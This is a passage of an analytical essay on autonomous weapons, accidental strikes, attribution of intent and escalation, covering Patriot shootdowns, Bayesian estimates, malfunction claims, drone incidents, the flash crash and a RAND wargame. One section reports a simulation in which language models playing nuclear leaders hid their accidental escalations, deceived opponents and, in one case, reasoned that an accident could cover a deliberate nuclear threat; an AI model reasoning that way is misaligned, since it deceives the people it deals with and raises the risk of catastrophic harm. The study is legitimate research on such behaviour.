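None of this shows that people would have done better. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 even though their ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing. Scharre grants that humans kill friendly troops and civilians by mistake and sometimes commit atrocities deliberately, and that autonomous systems may well outperform them under normal conditions. Autopilots, for example, have made flying safer. He worries about conditions the designers did not foresee, where a person can sometimes depart from instructions but a machine cannot.

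Patriot's record in 2003 also supports the defenders of automation. The Defense Science Board judged eight of its nine engagements with Iraqi ballistic missiles successful and the ninth probably so, and none of those missiles caused damage or loss of life. The crews could hardly have achieved this without automation, because an interception allows so little time. A weapon that fires less readily will also fail to stop more real threats. In February 1991, a timing error in Patriot's software left a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia unable to track an incoming Scud, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers. A fair assessment has to count both the friendly aircraft shot down and the missiles let through.

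To settle whether autonomy makes mistaken strikes more or less likely, researchers would have to compare human crews, autonomous systems and supervised systems on the same task, with the same mix of hostile, friendly and civilian traffic and the same time to decide. They would need to record wrong engagements per opportunity as well as per shot, because the Patriot figures differ so much between the two measures. They would also need to record how errors cluster, because two systems with the same average error rate can differ greatly in how many errors they make on their worst day. In live operations, a military could introduce the software to some units before others, in random order, and tell investigators which strikes used it. The Somalia data lack both the random order and the disclosure.

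Exercises could supply part of this evidence, but rare errors take many trials to measure. By a standard statistical rule, a tester who wants to be 95 per cent confident that an error rate is below one in *N* needs about 3*N* independent trials without an error. Showing that a new system errs less often than Patriot's one shootdown in 20,500 sorties would therefore take about 61,500 sorties without an error, one and a half times as many as the coalition flew in that month of war. Thousands of sorties over the same desert, against the same software, may not count as independent trials, because they may repeat a single test and never include the cases that cause errors, such as a lorry that the software mistakes for a rocket launcher.

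## How the injured state judges intent and decides whether to retaliate

A government usually has to respond within hours or days when another state's weapon strikes its territory or forces. It may have little evidence except wreckage, a radar track and whatever the weapon's owner chooses to disclose. Its decision depends partly on how strongly it suspects the strike was deliberate, but also on whether anyone died, what the public expects and how dangerous it would be to wait.

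### Ownership, intent and blame

After a strike, officials have to work out who owned the weapon, whether the owner meant it to hit what it hit, and who is to blame. People often confuse these questions, but answering one does not answer the others.

It is hard to tell from wreckage who owned a drone when drones from many countries contain the same commercial parts. Someone other than the owner may also have taken control of the weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) cites an argument that any weapon able to pick out the right targets in the chaos of battle will need software so complex that hackers can find flaws in it. Governments have also staged attacks on themselves. *Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) lists several such "false-flag" operations, including the shelling of Mainila in 1939, when the Soviet Union fired on its own village,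 blamed Finland and invaded four days later.

Knowing the owner does not reveal the owner's intent, since a government may have ordered a patrol without ordering the shot.

A state can be blamed for a strike it did not intend, for example because it sent a poorly tested weapon to a busy border. Leys reports a study in which people held civilian and military leaders no less responsible for bad outcomes, including lethal malfunctions, when the weapons were autonomous. The state could therefore face demands for punishment even if everyone accepted that the strike was accidental. Such blame is separate from the legal question of whether an unintended strike gives the victim a right of self-defence.

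An incident sometimes outrages the public before anyone knows its cause. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the sinking of the battleship USS Maine in 1898 outraged Americans although nobody knew whether Spain had attacked the ship or an accident had destroyed it. The United States declared war on Spain within months.

### Why a rival's accident looks like a plan

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that governments tend to see other states' behaviour as more centralised, planned and coordinated than it is. Officials see the confusion and improvisation behind their own government's acts, but only the results of a rival's. A plan is also a more satisfying explanation than chance, because it can account for several events at once. In December 1966, for instance, American aircraft bombed targets near Hanoi while Polish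 diplomats were trying to arrange secret peace talks. The US government had approved the raids weeks earlier and bad weather had delayed them, but the North Vietnamese took the timing as deliberate pressure and the talks collapsed.

The fundamental attribution error is the tendency to explain other people's conduct by their character or intentions and overlook their circumstances. Advanced weapons may encourage this error. If a military has spent years advertising the accuracy of its missiles, foreign officials will find it hard to believe that one hit the wrong building by mistake.

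Jervis relied on historical cases and did not measure how often governments make this mistake. Suspicion is also often justified, since most missiles that hit a military target were aimed at it. Setting out the inference in numbers helps distinguish a biased judgement from a reasonable one.

### Estimating the probability of intent

Suppose an autonomous missile battery in a neighbouring state fires and destroys a radar site. The injured government considers two explanations, a deliberate attack and an accident. It estimates that a deliberate attack would hit this radar with probability 0.6, because blinding the defender is a sensible opening move. It estimates that an accidental shot would hit it with probability 0.1, because a stray missile could have landed in many other places. Both figures are invented.

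Bayes' theorem combines these estimates with a prior, *p*. This is the probability of intent that the government would have assigned to a strike by this neighbour before learning what it had hit:

probability of intent = 0.6*p* / [0.6*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)]

In calm times the prior might be 5 per cent. Out of 1,000 strikes, 50 would be deliberate, and 30 of those would hit the radar. The other 950 would be accidental, and 95 of those would hit it. So 30 of the 125 hits, or 24 per cent, would be deliberate. In a crisis, with a prior of 60 per cent, the same calculation gives 360 deliberate hits out of 400, or 90 per cent. The whole difference comes from the government's earlier view of its neighbour, since the damage and the reasoning are the same in both cases.

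The result also depends on how likely the government thinks it is that an accident would hit the radar. The table varies only this probability and keeps the one for a deliberate attack at 0.6.

| Probability that an accident would hit the radar | Probability of intent in calm times (prior 5%) | Probability of intent in a crisis (prior 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, as above | 24% | 90% |
| 0.02, if officials underrate accidents | 61% | 98% |
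| 0.4, if the weapon's software seeks out radars | 7% | 69% |

The second row is one way to express Jervis's bias. Officials who cannot imagine how an accident could hit something so important will conclude, even in calm times, that the strike was probably deliberate.

When an autonomous weapon hits a valuable military target, the choice of target is weak evidence of intent. A missile that flies off course may land anywhere, but software trained to find radars will tend to find a radar even when nobody has authorised an attack. The state that owns the weapon knows what the software looks for, but the injured state may not, so the two governments can reason correctly from the same strike and reach different conclusions about whether it was deliberate.

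Repeated strikes can also mislead officials. If a second radar explodes ten minutes later and officials treat the two strikes as independent, their calm-time estimate of the chance that the attack was deliberate rises from 24 to 65 per cent. But if the weapons share a flaw, one wrong shot makes another likely. In the extreme case, where the flaw makes a second hit as likely as a deliberate campaign would, the estimate should stay at 24 per cent.

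The government's response depends on both the probability of intent and the harm that each possible mistake would do. Suppose it has to choose at once between retaliating and holding back. Let *W* be the harm from retaliating for an accident and *M* the harm from letting a deliberate attack pass. Retaliation has the lower expected harm if the probability of intent exceeds *W*/(*W* + *M*). If a needless war would be three times as bad as a missed response, the threshold is 75 per cent, so the government holds back in calm times and retaliates in the crisis. If the radar protected forces that a second attack could destroy, letting a deliberate attack pass might be four times as harmful as a mistaken reprisal. The threshold then falls to 20 per cent, and the government retaliates even in calm times, although it thinks the strike was probably an accident.

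Real governments can also wait, investigate, raise their alert level or protest, and waiting is valuable if better evidence is coming.

### What a claim of malfunction is worth

An owner who announces that "the machine malfunctioned" gives the injured state little information, because it might well say the same to hide a deliberate attack. Economists call such a message cheap talk, meaning that the sender faces no penalty for sending it and the receiver cannot check it. A statement should change the estimate of intent only if an innocent owner is more likely to make it than a guilty one. If both would claim a malfunction nine times out of ten, the crisis estimate of intent stays at 90 per cent.

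A claim of malfunction can carry some information even though a deliberate attacker could also make it. A government that strikes to intimidate a rival wants the rival to know the strike was deliberate, so it has no reason to blame a machine. If only half of deliberate attackers would claim a malfunction, compared with nine in ten innocent owners, the claim lowers the estimated probability that the strike was deliberate from 90 to 83 per cent in a crisis and from 24 to 15 per cent in calm times. To lower it further, the owner has to do something that a deliberate attacker would find difficult or expensive to imitate.

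The weapon's owner could give the injured state its logs. Leys notes that the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon advisory panel that studied the Patriot shootdowns, suggested in 2016 that autonomous systems carry a "black box" to record why they acted as they did. He doubts that a report written after the event would do much good once a malfunction had led to fighting. The owner would also have to reveal what the weapon's sensors can detect and which objects its software treats as targets, and an enemy could use this information to evade or deceive the weapon. The injured state may suspect that the owner has edited the files. Logs are most convincing when they match evidence the injured state already holds, such as its own radar recordings or a computer recovered from the wreckage. Even an unedited log may show only that the software gave an object a high score as a target, without explaining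 why.

Inspection is harder to fake than a release of selected files because foreign experts can choose what to examine. They can test the same software on the same kind of input and see whether the error recurs. But the owner loses more control over its secrets and may have to admit a rival's officers to an operational base, so even an innocent owner may refuse. Suppose that six in ten innocent owners would accept inspection and only one in 20 guilty ones. In a crisis, acceptance would lower the estimated probability of guilt from 90 to 43 per cent, which still leaves considerable suspicion, while refusal would raise it to 96 per cent.

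A prompt admission reveals fewer secrets but is politically damaging for the state that owns the weapon. That state accepts responsibility before it knows the full facts, exposes itself to claims for compensation and embarrasses its own commanders. A quick admission is more believable because the owner has had less time to see how others react and invent a story to suit. But an early explanation may also be wrong, and a government that has to correct its first account will look as if it lied. The safest early statement probably includes only what the owner knows, such as that the weapon was its own, that nobody ordered the strike and that an investigation has begun.

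The owner can also stand down other weapons of the same type. This protects the injured state from a repeat of the incident whether or not it believes the owner's explanation, and the injured state can observe part of the change itself, for example when radars stop transmitting. An owner that suspects a shared fault has its own reason to stand the weapons down, as American commanders did when they put the Patriot launchers on standby. An attacker planning further strikes would lose the means to carry them out. But an innocent owner also gives up part of its defences, possibly during a crisis with the state it is trying to reassure, and an attacker that wanted to destroy only one target would lose little by standing its weapons down.

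### The claim as a way out and as a disguise

A malfunction claim can be useful even when nobody can verify it. In the first of Leys's five imagined crises, a Russian air-defence battery near the Syria-Turkey border shoots down a Turkish military jet in Turkish airspace, with several prominent Turkish politicians aboard. Russia says it does not know why the battery fired but suspects a fault in the autonomous targeting system. Turkey demands American military action under the NATO treaty, and American public opinion strongly supports Turkey.

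Leys assumes that the United States would rather not fight Russia. The American government could say that a possible accident neither requires nor justifies a military response, and press for international inspections or the withdrawal of the batteries. Leys argues that it may not matter whether the weapon malfunctioned: "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." The government needs an explanation plausible enough to offer its allies and voters, but does not have to believe it.

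In this scenario, the malfunction claim mainly gives the United States a way to avoid war, and Russia too if it wants one. Turkey has lost its politicians and gains much less from the claim. Leys also concedes that national leaders may hold the owner responsible anyway and feel that they must retaliate to preserve their credibility. His scenario makes it plausible that a malfunction claim could keep an ally out of a war, but it gives weaker support to the idea that the claim would satisfy the injured state.

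One serious argument against readily accepting claims of malfunction is that an aggressor could then destroy something valuable, blame the software and escape retaliation. Suppose that in one decade states suffer ten real accidents and one attack disguised as an accident, so that ten of 11 malfunction claims are true. If the success of that attack encourages others, and the next decade brings ten accidents and ten disguised attacks, only half the claims are true. States whose systems really did malfunction would then find it harder to convince anyone, so routinely accepting excuses to keep the peace could eventually make real accidents more dangerous.

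Disguising a deliberate attack as a malfunction has its own difficulties. The attack has to look like an error, which rules out many of the targets the aggressor would most like to hit. A second "malfunction" that helps the same side will attract suspicion, and people who know of the order may leak it. By claiming a malfunction, the owner also tells its allies and customers that its weapons are unreliable. These difficulties are greatest for a large campaign and smallest for a single strike in a place where accidents are already common.

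The injured state can accept the claim of a malfunction and still impose a penalty, such as compensation and the removal of the battery, so that an attacker gains little by passing off a deliberate strike as an accident. Leys's proposed withdrawal of Russian batteries would work this way. But the penalty must not be so harsh that a state whose system really did malfunction would rather deny it than admit it promptly. Whether a malfunction claim calms a crisis or invites abuse depends largely on whether the injured government can set a penalty between those limits and persuade its public that it is enough.

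### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London simulated crises between two nuclear powers and built accidents into them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders in 21 games totaling 329 turns. The fictional states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union of around 1960, and the crises included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a feared first strike.

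On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then issued a public signal of its intentions and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. The side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, and a large enough gain ended the game.

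Accidents could happen whenever a model chose an action at or above the level of openly considering nuclear weapons. The probability was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. An accident made the chosen action one to three steps more extreme. The opponent saw this action, but only the affected model was told that it was unintended. That model could explain the accident in its next public statement, and Payne prompted it to consider doing so.

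Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in all. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and some tried to exploit the confusion. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably. In another game, Claude reasoned that its accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. Accidents also produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen an extreme action short of all-out war.

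The models also treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 attributed the escalation to a "consistent escalation bias". Payne regards this as a textbook case of the fundamental attribution error, and his figures provide some support. Actions far exceeded the announced intention in roughly 105 of about 650 cases, and the 46 accidents could account for up to two-fifths of these, so a player who always assumed intent would have been wrong quite often. But Payne illustrates the pattern with quotations and does not report how often models considered an accident and rejected it. Several models also regularly deceived their opponents, which gave those opponents good reason for suspicion.

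The silence about their own accidents is easier to explain as strategy. The opponent would have had little reason to believe an admission, since it had no logs to inspect and had often seen signals that did not match actions. The rules rewarded territorial gains, with no separate reward for calming the crisis. A reputation for recklessness might frighten the other side, whereas an admission could reveal a reluctance to escalate on purpose, a concern Claude raised after one accident.

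Payne leaves open whether the models stayed silent because ambiguity was strategically useful or because they lacked the habit of communicating in this way. The second explanation fits the wider results. None of the models ever chose any of the eight conciliatory actions available, even when losing badly, so their silence may be part of a general failure to conciliate. Running the same crises with a reward for avoiding war and a means of verifying accidents could help separate the two explanations. If the models still said nothing, strategy would be a less convincing explanation.

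The study offers only limited evidence about human leaders. Language models learn from human writing, including much Cold War strategy, but they do not fear dying in a nuclear war. Real leaders can also use private channels, consult allies and spend days on a reply. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, President Kennedy told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that an American aircraft had entered Soviet airspace through a navigational error, and expressed regret. Kennedy would have gained little by staying silent, because Khrushchev had already complained about the flight. Still, his reply shows that leaders sometimes make this kind of admission, which was missing from all 21 games.

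The results are more directly relevant to governments that use language models as advisers. A model that treats an accident as an opportunity may not offer disclosure as an option, and a busy official may not notice. Payne cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and newer models have since replaced the three he tested.

### Deaths and public support for retaliation

A calculation of intent leaves out anger, honour and concern for reputation. In a study accepted by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Dafoe and colleagues tested whether a fatal incident increases public support for force even when it reveals nothing new about the other side's intentions. They surveyed 1,761 Americans online in February 2016, all of whom read about a dispute between the United States and China over military operations in the East China Sea.

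The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the story:

- No incident occurred.
- China intentionally shot down an American military plane that was trespassing, and the pilot died.
- A Chinese plane made several dangerously close passes and collided with an American plane, killing the American pilot.
- A Chinese plane made the same kind of passes but narrowly missed.
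- An American pilot died when his plane crashed in a storm during a routine patrol.

Forty per cent of respondents supported using military force to back American claims when there was no incident, and 64 per cent did after the deliberate attack. The share willing to accept at least a low risk of war rose from 42 to 58 per cent, and the share willing to accept some military deaths from 27 to 38 per cent. These effects were six to ten times as large as the effect of telling people that American forces in the area were stronger than China's instead of weaker.

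The comparison most relevant to accidents is between the collision and the near miss. The Chinese pilot behaved in the same dangerous way in both stories, and only chance determined whether anyone died. Respondents' views of China's military intentions hardly differed between the two, but support for force was 58 per cent after the collision and 46 per cent after the near miss. Willingness to bear economic costs was also higher after the collision, at 66 per cent compared with 58 per cent. Increases in tolerance for military deaths and for the risk of war were too small to rule out chance.

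The storm produced no detectable increase in support for any of the tougher measures. A pilot's death therefore increased support for force only when it resulted from a confrontation with a rival. People who read about the attack or the collision also gave more weight to punishing China and honouring the dead pilot, and less to the risks of war. Dafoe and colleagues interpret this as a concern for honour and reputation, though they say more work is needed to separate the two.

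The collision case suggests that an owner could prove its innocence and still face a public that wants retaliation. But the experiment did not include a completely innocent mistake by the other side, because China caused the collision by flying aggressively and had no part in the storm. An autonomous drone that rammed a plane while harassing it would resemble the collision. A weapon that strayed over a border during peaceful relations might provoke less anger, since there would be no confrontation to make the deaths seem hostile. The experiment also did not test how people respond to learning that a machine made the mistake.

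The respondents were ordinary Americans reacting to an imaginary event, with no responsibility for the consequences. Earlier pilot studies, including one in China, gave similar results. A leader may resist the public's anger or keep the incident secret, but once a death becomes public, restraint is politically harder. Dafoe and colleagues argue from past crises that a public apology, especially one that involves a sacrifice, can make restraint easier by letting the injured state save face, but they did not test apologies in the survey.

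### When the loss is only a machine

Leaders face less pressure to retaliate if an incident destroys equipment but kills nobody. In Leys's second scenario, China declares an air-defence zone over disputed islands in the South China Sea, and the United States sends patrols to challenge it. A Chinese drone harasses an American F-35 fighter and its four autonomous escorts. One escort's software classifies the drone as an imminent danger to the fighter. The escort is too close to fire, so it rams the drone. Each side accuses the other of recklessness, and both send more uncrewed patrols.

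Leys expects that both governments would be less likely to escalate than after a pilot's death. He compares the American outcry when Iran detained ten US sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized an American underwater drone that December. But the lower risk to pilots may encourage leaders to order patrols they would otherwise avoid. He concludes that autonomous weapons may make crises over disputed territory "more likely but less dangerous".

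In *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg developed the same idea into a theory and tested it on remotely piloted drones. He argues that drones make leaders more willing to begin an operation because no crew can be killed or captured. Losing a drone also creates less demand for revenge than losing a crew, and drones can collect intelligence that helps a government understand an incident and choose a more measured response.

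He opens with two incidents on the Turkish border. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace. Russia denied losing an aircraft and took no visible action. The following month Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and a pilot died. Russia bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, struck a Turkish supply convoy, sent warships with air-defence missiles to the Mediterranean and imposed sanctions. Russia may have reacted less strongly to the first incident because the drone had no crew. It may also have reacted more strongly to the second because the jet was its second loss in two months, and it could hardly retaliate for a drone it denied owning.

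Lin-Greenberg therefore ran experiments that varied only the kind of aircraft. He asked members of the public and military personnel whether they would launch an operation, how they would respond to a shootdown and what they would do about an intruding aircraft. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) also reports "comparative wargames", in which groups of national security professionals worked through the same crisis, except that some lost a drone and others a crewed aircraft. A wargame shows how people reason their way to a decision but produces few group decisions, so he checked the results with a survey experiment. He found that drones increase the use of force but help limit escalation afterwards. The 2019 study draws the same conclusion from American reconnaissance flights during the Cold War and several decades of Israeli drone operations.

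A later case fits the theory, but only narrowly. In June 2019, at a time of high tension, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. The World (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war. President Trump had approved air strikes in response but said he called them off because killing about 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. Both the lack of a crew and a late estimate of Iranian deaths mattered to his explanation.

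The total danger depends on how often incidents happen as well as how likely each one is to escalate. Suppose crewed patrols lead to two shootdowns a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of starting serious fighting, for an expected 0.1 serious clashes a year. If the chance falls to 1 per cent for drones, the expected number is the same with ten shootdowns a year and higher with more than ten. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making it seem less risky. Lin-Greenberg's evidence supports the view that states use drones more readily and show more restraint after losing one, but an experiment that presents one crisis at a time cannot show how many extra crises drones would cause over a year.

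His findings about restraint also apply to the state that loses the machine. If an autonomous weapon fails and kills foreign soldiers, the provocation experiments are a better guide to how the injured state will react, because it has lost people while the owner has lost little. An owner that judges a patrol only by the risk to its own forces will underestimate the danger of retaliation. If the American escort in Leys's scenario had rammed a Chinese fighter and killed its pilot, China would have had to decide how to respond to the death, even though the United States had lost no one.

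## Machine-speed exchanges, weapons that cannot be recalled and automated threats

A government that has lost an aircraft or a radar site can usually take hours or days to decide whether to retaliate. But if both sides have set their weapons to fire without human approval, one side's weapons may retaliate against a mistaken attack within seconds, before either government knows about the mistake. There is no public record of a large battle between two automated forces, so the evidence on this danger comes from financial markets, simple models, a wargame and survey experiments.

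### From the flash crash to the "flash war"

On 6 May 2010 American share prices, already down that day, fell a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) puts the temporary loss at around a trillion dollars. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published the official account that September as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

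They traced the crash to one large order in a nervous market. At 2.32 p.m. an investment company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures that track an index of large American companies. The company's program sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the company's program sold faster. In one 14-second period the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Each program worked as designed, and the harm came from how the programs affected one another.

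At 2.45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Some individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, and a few changed hands for a cent. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by at least 60 per cent from those just before the crash.

In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel, which misled other traders' programs about the market. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation. An enemy in wartime would have a stronger motive to feed false signals to automated weapons.

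Leys compares rival weapons to trading programs that get caught in a loop of tit-for-tat selling before anybody notices. He warns that a military cannot predict with certainty when its own weapons might fire the first shot. Defence writers call the military version a "flash war", and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists it among the risks that analysts attribute to military AI. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, imagined a flash war in which US and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange and nobody is sure afterwards what caused it. Neither side in their story has deployed fully autonomous weapons, so a flash war in their sense can happen even when people make the final decision.

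The comparison with markets is limited because hostile forces lack the means that ended the crash. An exchange can halt all its buyers and sellers at once with a circuit breaker, a rule that suspends trading when prices move too far or too fast, but no operator can halt both sides in a conflict. The exchanges could also cancel the worst trades, but deaths cannot be undone. Trading programs interact every working day, which gives their owners some idea of how they behave together, while rival weapons may first interact in a crisis. Leys adds that militaries will keep replacing their systems, so lessons from one encounter may not apply to the next.

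Other differences make a runaway exchange less likely in war. A trader can resell the same contract repeatedly, but a missile battery soon runs out of missiles and takes time to reload. During the flash crash, many firms' programs paused because prices were moving too fast, which left fewer buyers and made some falls worse. In war, a weapon that pauses when its data look odd reduces the firing instead. Cyber and electronic warfare are probably more like the market, since they use no ammunition. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, argues that defenders in those fields have to let machines respond alone because a human decision would come too late.

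### A model of an automated exchange

Suppose that each engagement, meaning one weapon firing at one target, triggers *g* further engagements on average. One accidental shot leads to *g* shots in reply, those lead to *g*² more, and so on. After *n* rounds of replies the expected total, including the first shot, is

1 + *g* + *g*² + … + *g*ⁿ

If *g* is below 1, this total never exceeds 1/(1 − *g*), however long the exchange lasts. If *g* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until somebody intervenes or the weapons run out. The table gives expected totals for three invented values of *g*.

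| Further engagements triggered by each (*g*) | Total after 4 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 11 | 21 |
| 1.2 | 7.4 | 32 | 225 |

The value of *g* depends on how many weapons detect each engagement, how many of them may fire without human approval, and how likely those are to classify what they detect as an attack. Suppose that six enemy weapons detect each shot, that half of them have permission to fire, and that each of those has a 40 per cent chance of firing once in response. Then *g* is 6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 1.2. If the two forces keep further apart, so that only four weapons detect each shot, *g* falls to 0.8. It also falls to 0.8 if commanders give permission to a third of the weapons instead of half. A fairly small change in deployment can therefore decide whether an exchange dies out or grows. Commanders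 in a crisis tend to move forces closer together and loosen permission to fire, both of which raise *g*.

An exchange can also do less damage because it ends sooner. If each round takes 30 seconds and people need five minutes to halt the weapons, ten rounds pass, and with *g* at 1.2 the expected total is 32 engagements. If people need only two minutes, four rounds pass and the total is about seven. A 45-second delay before each automatic reply has the same effect, because each round then takes 75 seconds and only four fit into five minutes. Scharre's damage potential also rises with the time people take to intervene, but here the number of engagements per minute rises as well.

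Commanders could build such a delay into attack drones with fairly little military disadvantage, but not into the Phalanx, a shipboard gun that Leys describes. The Phalanx fires automatically at incoming missiles because waiting for approval might mean losing the ship. But shooting down a missile in flight kills nobody and gives the other side's weapons little new to react to, so a purely defensive gun should add little to *g* as long as it identifies its targets correctly.

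One cautious side can stop a runaway exchange, though it will take more fire than it returns. If one side's weapons fire 1.6 shots for each shot they receive and the other's fire 0.5, the exchange dies out because the product of the two numbers, 0.8, is below 1. If the aggressive side fires 2.4 shots for each one received, the product is 1.2 and the exchange grows despite the other side's caution.

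These totals are averages. If replies occur independently, about two in three exchanges with *g* at 1.2 will end without intervention, many after a shot or two, while the rest account for nearly all the damage. A commander who has seen several incidents end this way therefore can't conclude that *g* is below 1. Flaws in shared software would widen the range of outcomes further.

In real exchanges, *g* would not be constant. It would fall as weapons ran out and might rise as each side raised its alert level. The model also leaves out governments, which may themselves decide to escalate while the weapons are firing or after they have stopped.

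### RAND's wargame

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND used a wargame to study how people and machines might escalate a conflict together. They set it in a future East Asia where China is the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and every side has AI and autonomous systems. In a 2020 RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming*, Wong said the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could produce escalation at machine speed.

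According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's summary of the moves, China first declared that it would impose its will on the region. An American cyberattack then cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the central AI system that supported its decisions, but this had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy. China watched, then followed its AI's direction and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in the blockade, and it failed.

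China then began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt its submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies found this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, which suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

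Before the game, Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. She said that play changed completely once people died, and that the machines had "escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". The sequence of moves supports this only in part. By the Foundation's account, the players chose to sink the crewed submarine, so the first fatal step was a deliberate escalation. The machines contributed earlier, by making a move that the other side could not interpret and by providing targets that seemed low-risk to attack. RAND's summary reports that the speed of autonomous systems did lead to inadvertent escalation in the game, but none of the moves the Foundation describes resembles a flash crash.

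The players also tried to signal resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. China's lack of reaction during the exercises suggests a weakness in this kind of signal, because an opponent cannot see a software setting and may not know how to interpret it when told. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict.

Wong and colleagues concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and most of the forces in the field are machines, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. The American and Japanese side was closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. But the allies' more cautious arrangement let China decide when to escalate, and it was the allies who withdrew. Other militaries that expect the same result will have a reason to hand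 more decisions to machines, even though they know it is dangerous.

RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends games with other scenarios. A single game produces one sequence of events, and different players might have ignored the loss of an uncrewed cargo ship. The systems were also imaginary, so their behaviour depended on assumptions about future AI. Games with AI players, such as Payne's simulations, have not settled the question either. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and they answer the title's question by saying they do not know.

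### A weapon that nobody can call back

In the fifth of Leys's imagined crises, an American combat drone identifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defence system as hostile and attacks first. Both machines are lost, along with the logs that might have shown why each acted. A war begins in the South China Sea, and within days the two countries destroy much of each other's satellite communications and command networks in the Pacific. Before losing contact, the United States has ordered a few stealthy autonomous submersibles to sink any Chinese naval ship they meet.

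Two weeks later the United Nations brokers a ceasefire. While the two sides negotiate, one of the submersibles, which cannot receive word of the ceasefire, sinks a Chinese cruiser in the Strait of Malacca. American officials have to admit that they cannot recall the submersibles until they restore their satellites, and China breaks off the talks.

The submersible is carrying out its order without malfunctioning or mistaking its target, but its owner can no longer withdraw that order. Its ability to operate without communications was useful during the war and is now an obstacle to peace.

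Leys uses the case to illustrate the economist Thomas Schelling's point in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that coercion needs a credible assurance as well as a credible threat. A robbery victim who expects to be shot whether or not he hands over the money may as well fight. Similarly, China gains little from a ceasefire if American weapons will keep sinking its ships, even if the American government sincerely wants them to stop.

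The assurance would be weak. Suppose, for illustration, that six submersibles remain at sea and that each has a 1 per cent chance per day of finding and sinking a Chinese warship. The chance that a 30-day ceasefire passes without a sinking is then 0.99 to the power of 180, or about 16 per cent. The United States could tell China where the submersibles are patrolling so that Chinese ships could avoid them, but that would reveal valuable secrets to a country it may soon be fighting again. It could also have programmed the weapons to go dormant after ten days, which would have saved the cruiser but could not have reassured China beforehand unless China could check the software.

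Crewed vessels have caused the same problem. In May 1945 the German submarine U-2336 sank two merchant ships off Scotland three days after the German navy had ordered its submarines to stop attacking, apparently because the order had not reached it. The surrender went ahead because Germany was already beaten and no negotiations were at risk. Leys compares an autonomous submersible to the Japanese soldiers who stayed in the jungle for years after 1945 because they had not heard, or did not believe, that the war was over. He considers the soldiers essentially harmless because they could not endanger the peace, though one group on the Philippine island of Lubang killed some 30 people. A submersible that can sink a cruiser poses a much greater threat to a settlement. A crew might also hear a news broadcast and question whether its orders still apply, which an autonomous submersible can't do unless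 its designers have given it a way.

### Threats that leave something to chance

A state can also give up control on purpose to make a threat more believable. Leys cites a proposal to use weapons that nobody can recall as a deterrent, and Schelling explained the underlying logic decades earlier in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A government that threatens to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is threatening its own destruction, so its opponent has good reason to doubt it. But the government can take a step that creates some risk of war, such as sending troops into a confrontation that might get out of hand. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". War could then start without either side choosing it, and the side less willing to bear that risk gives way.

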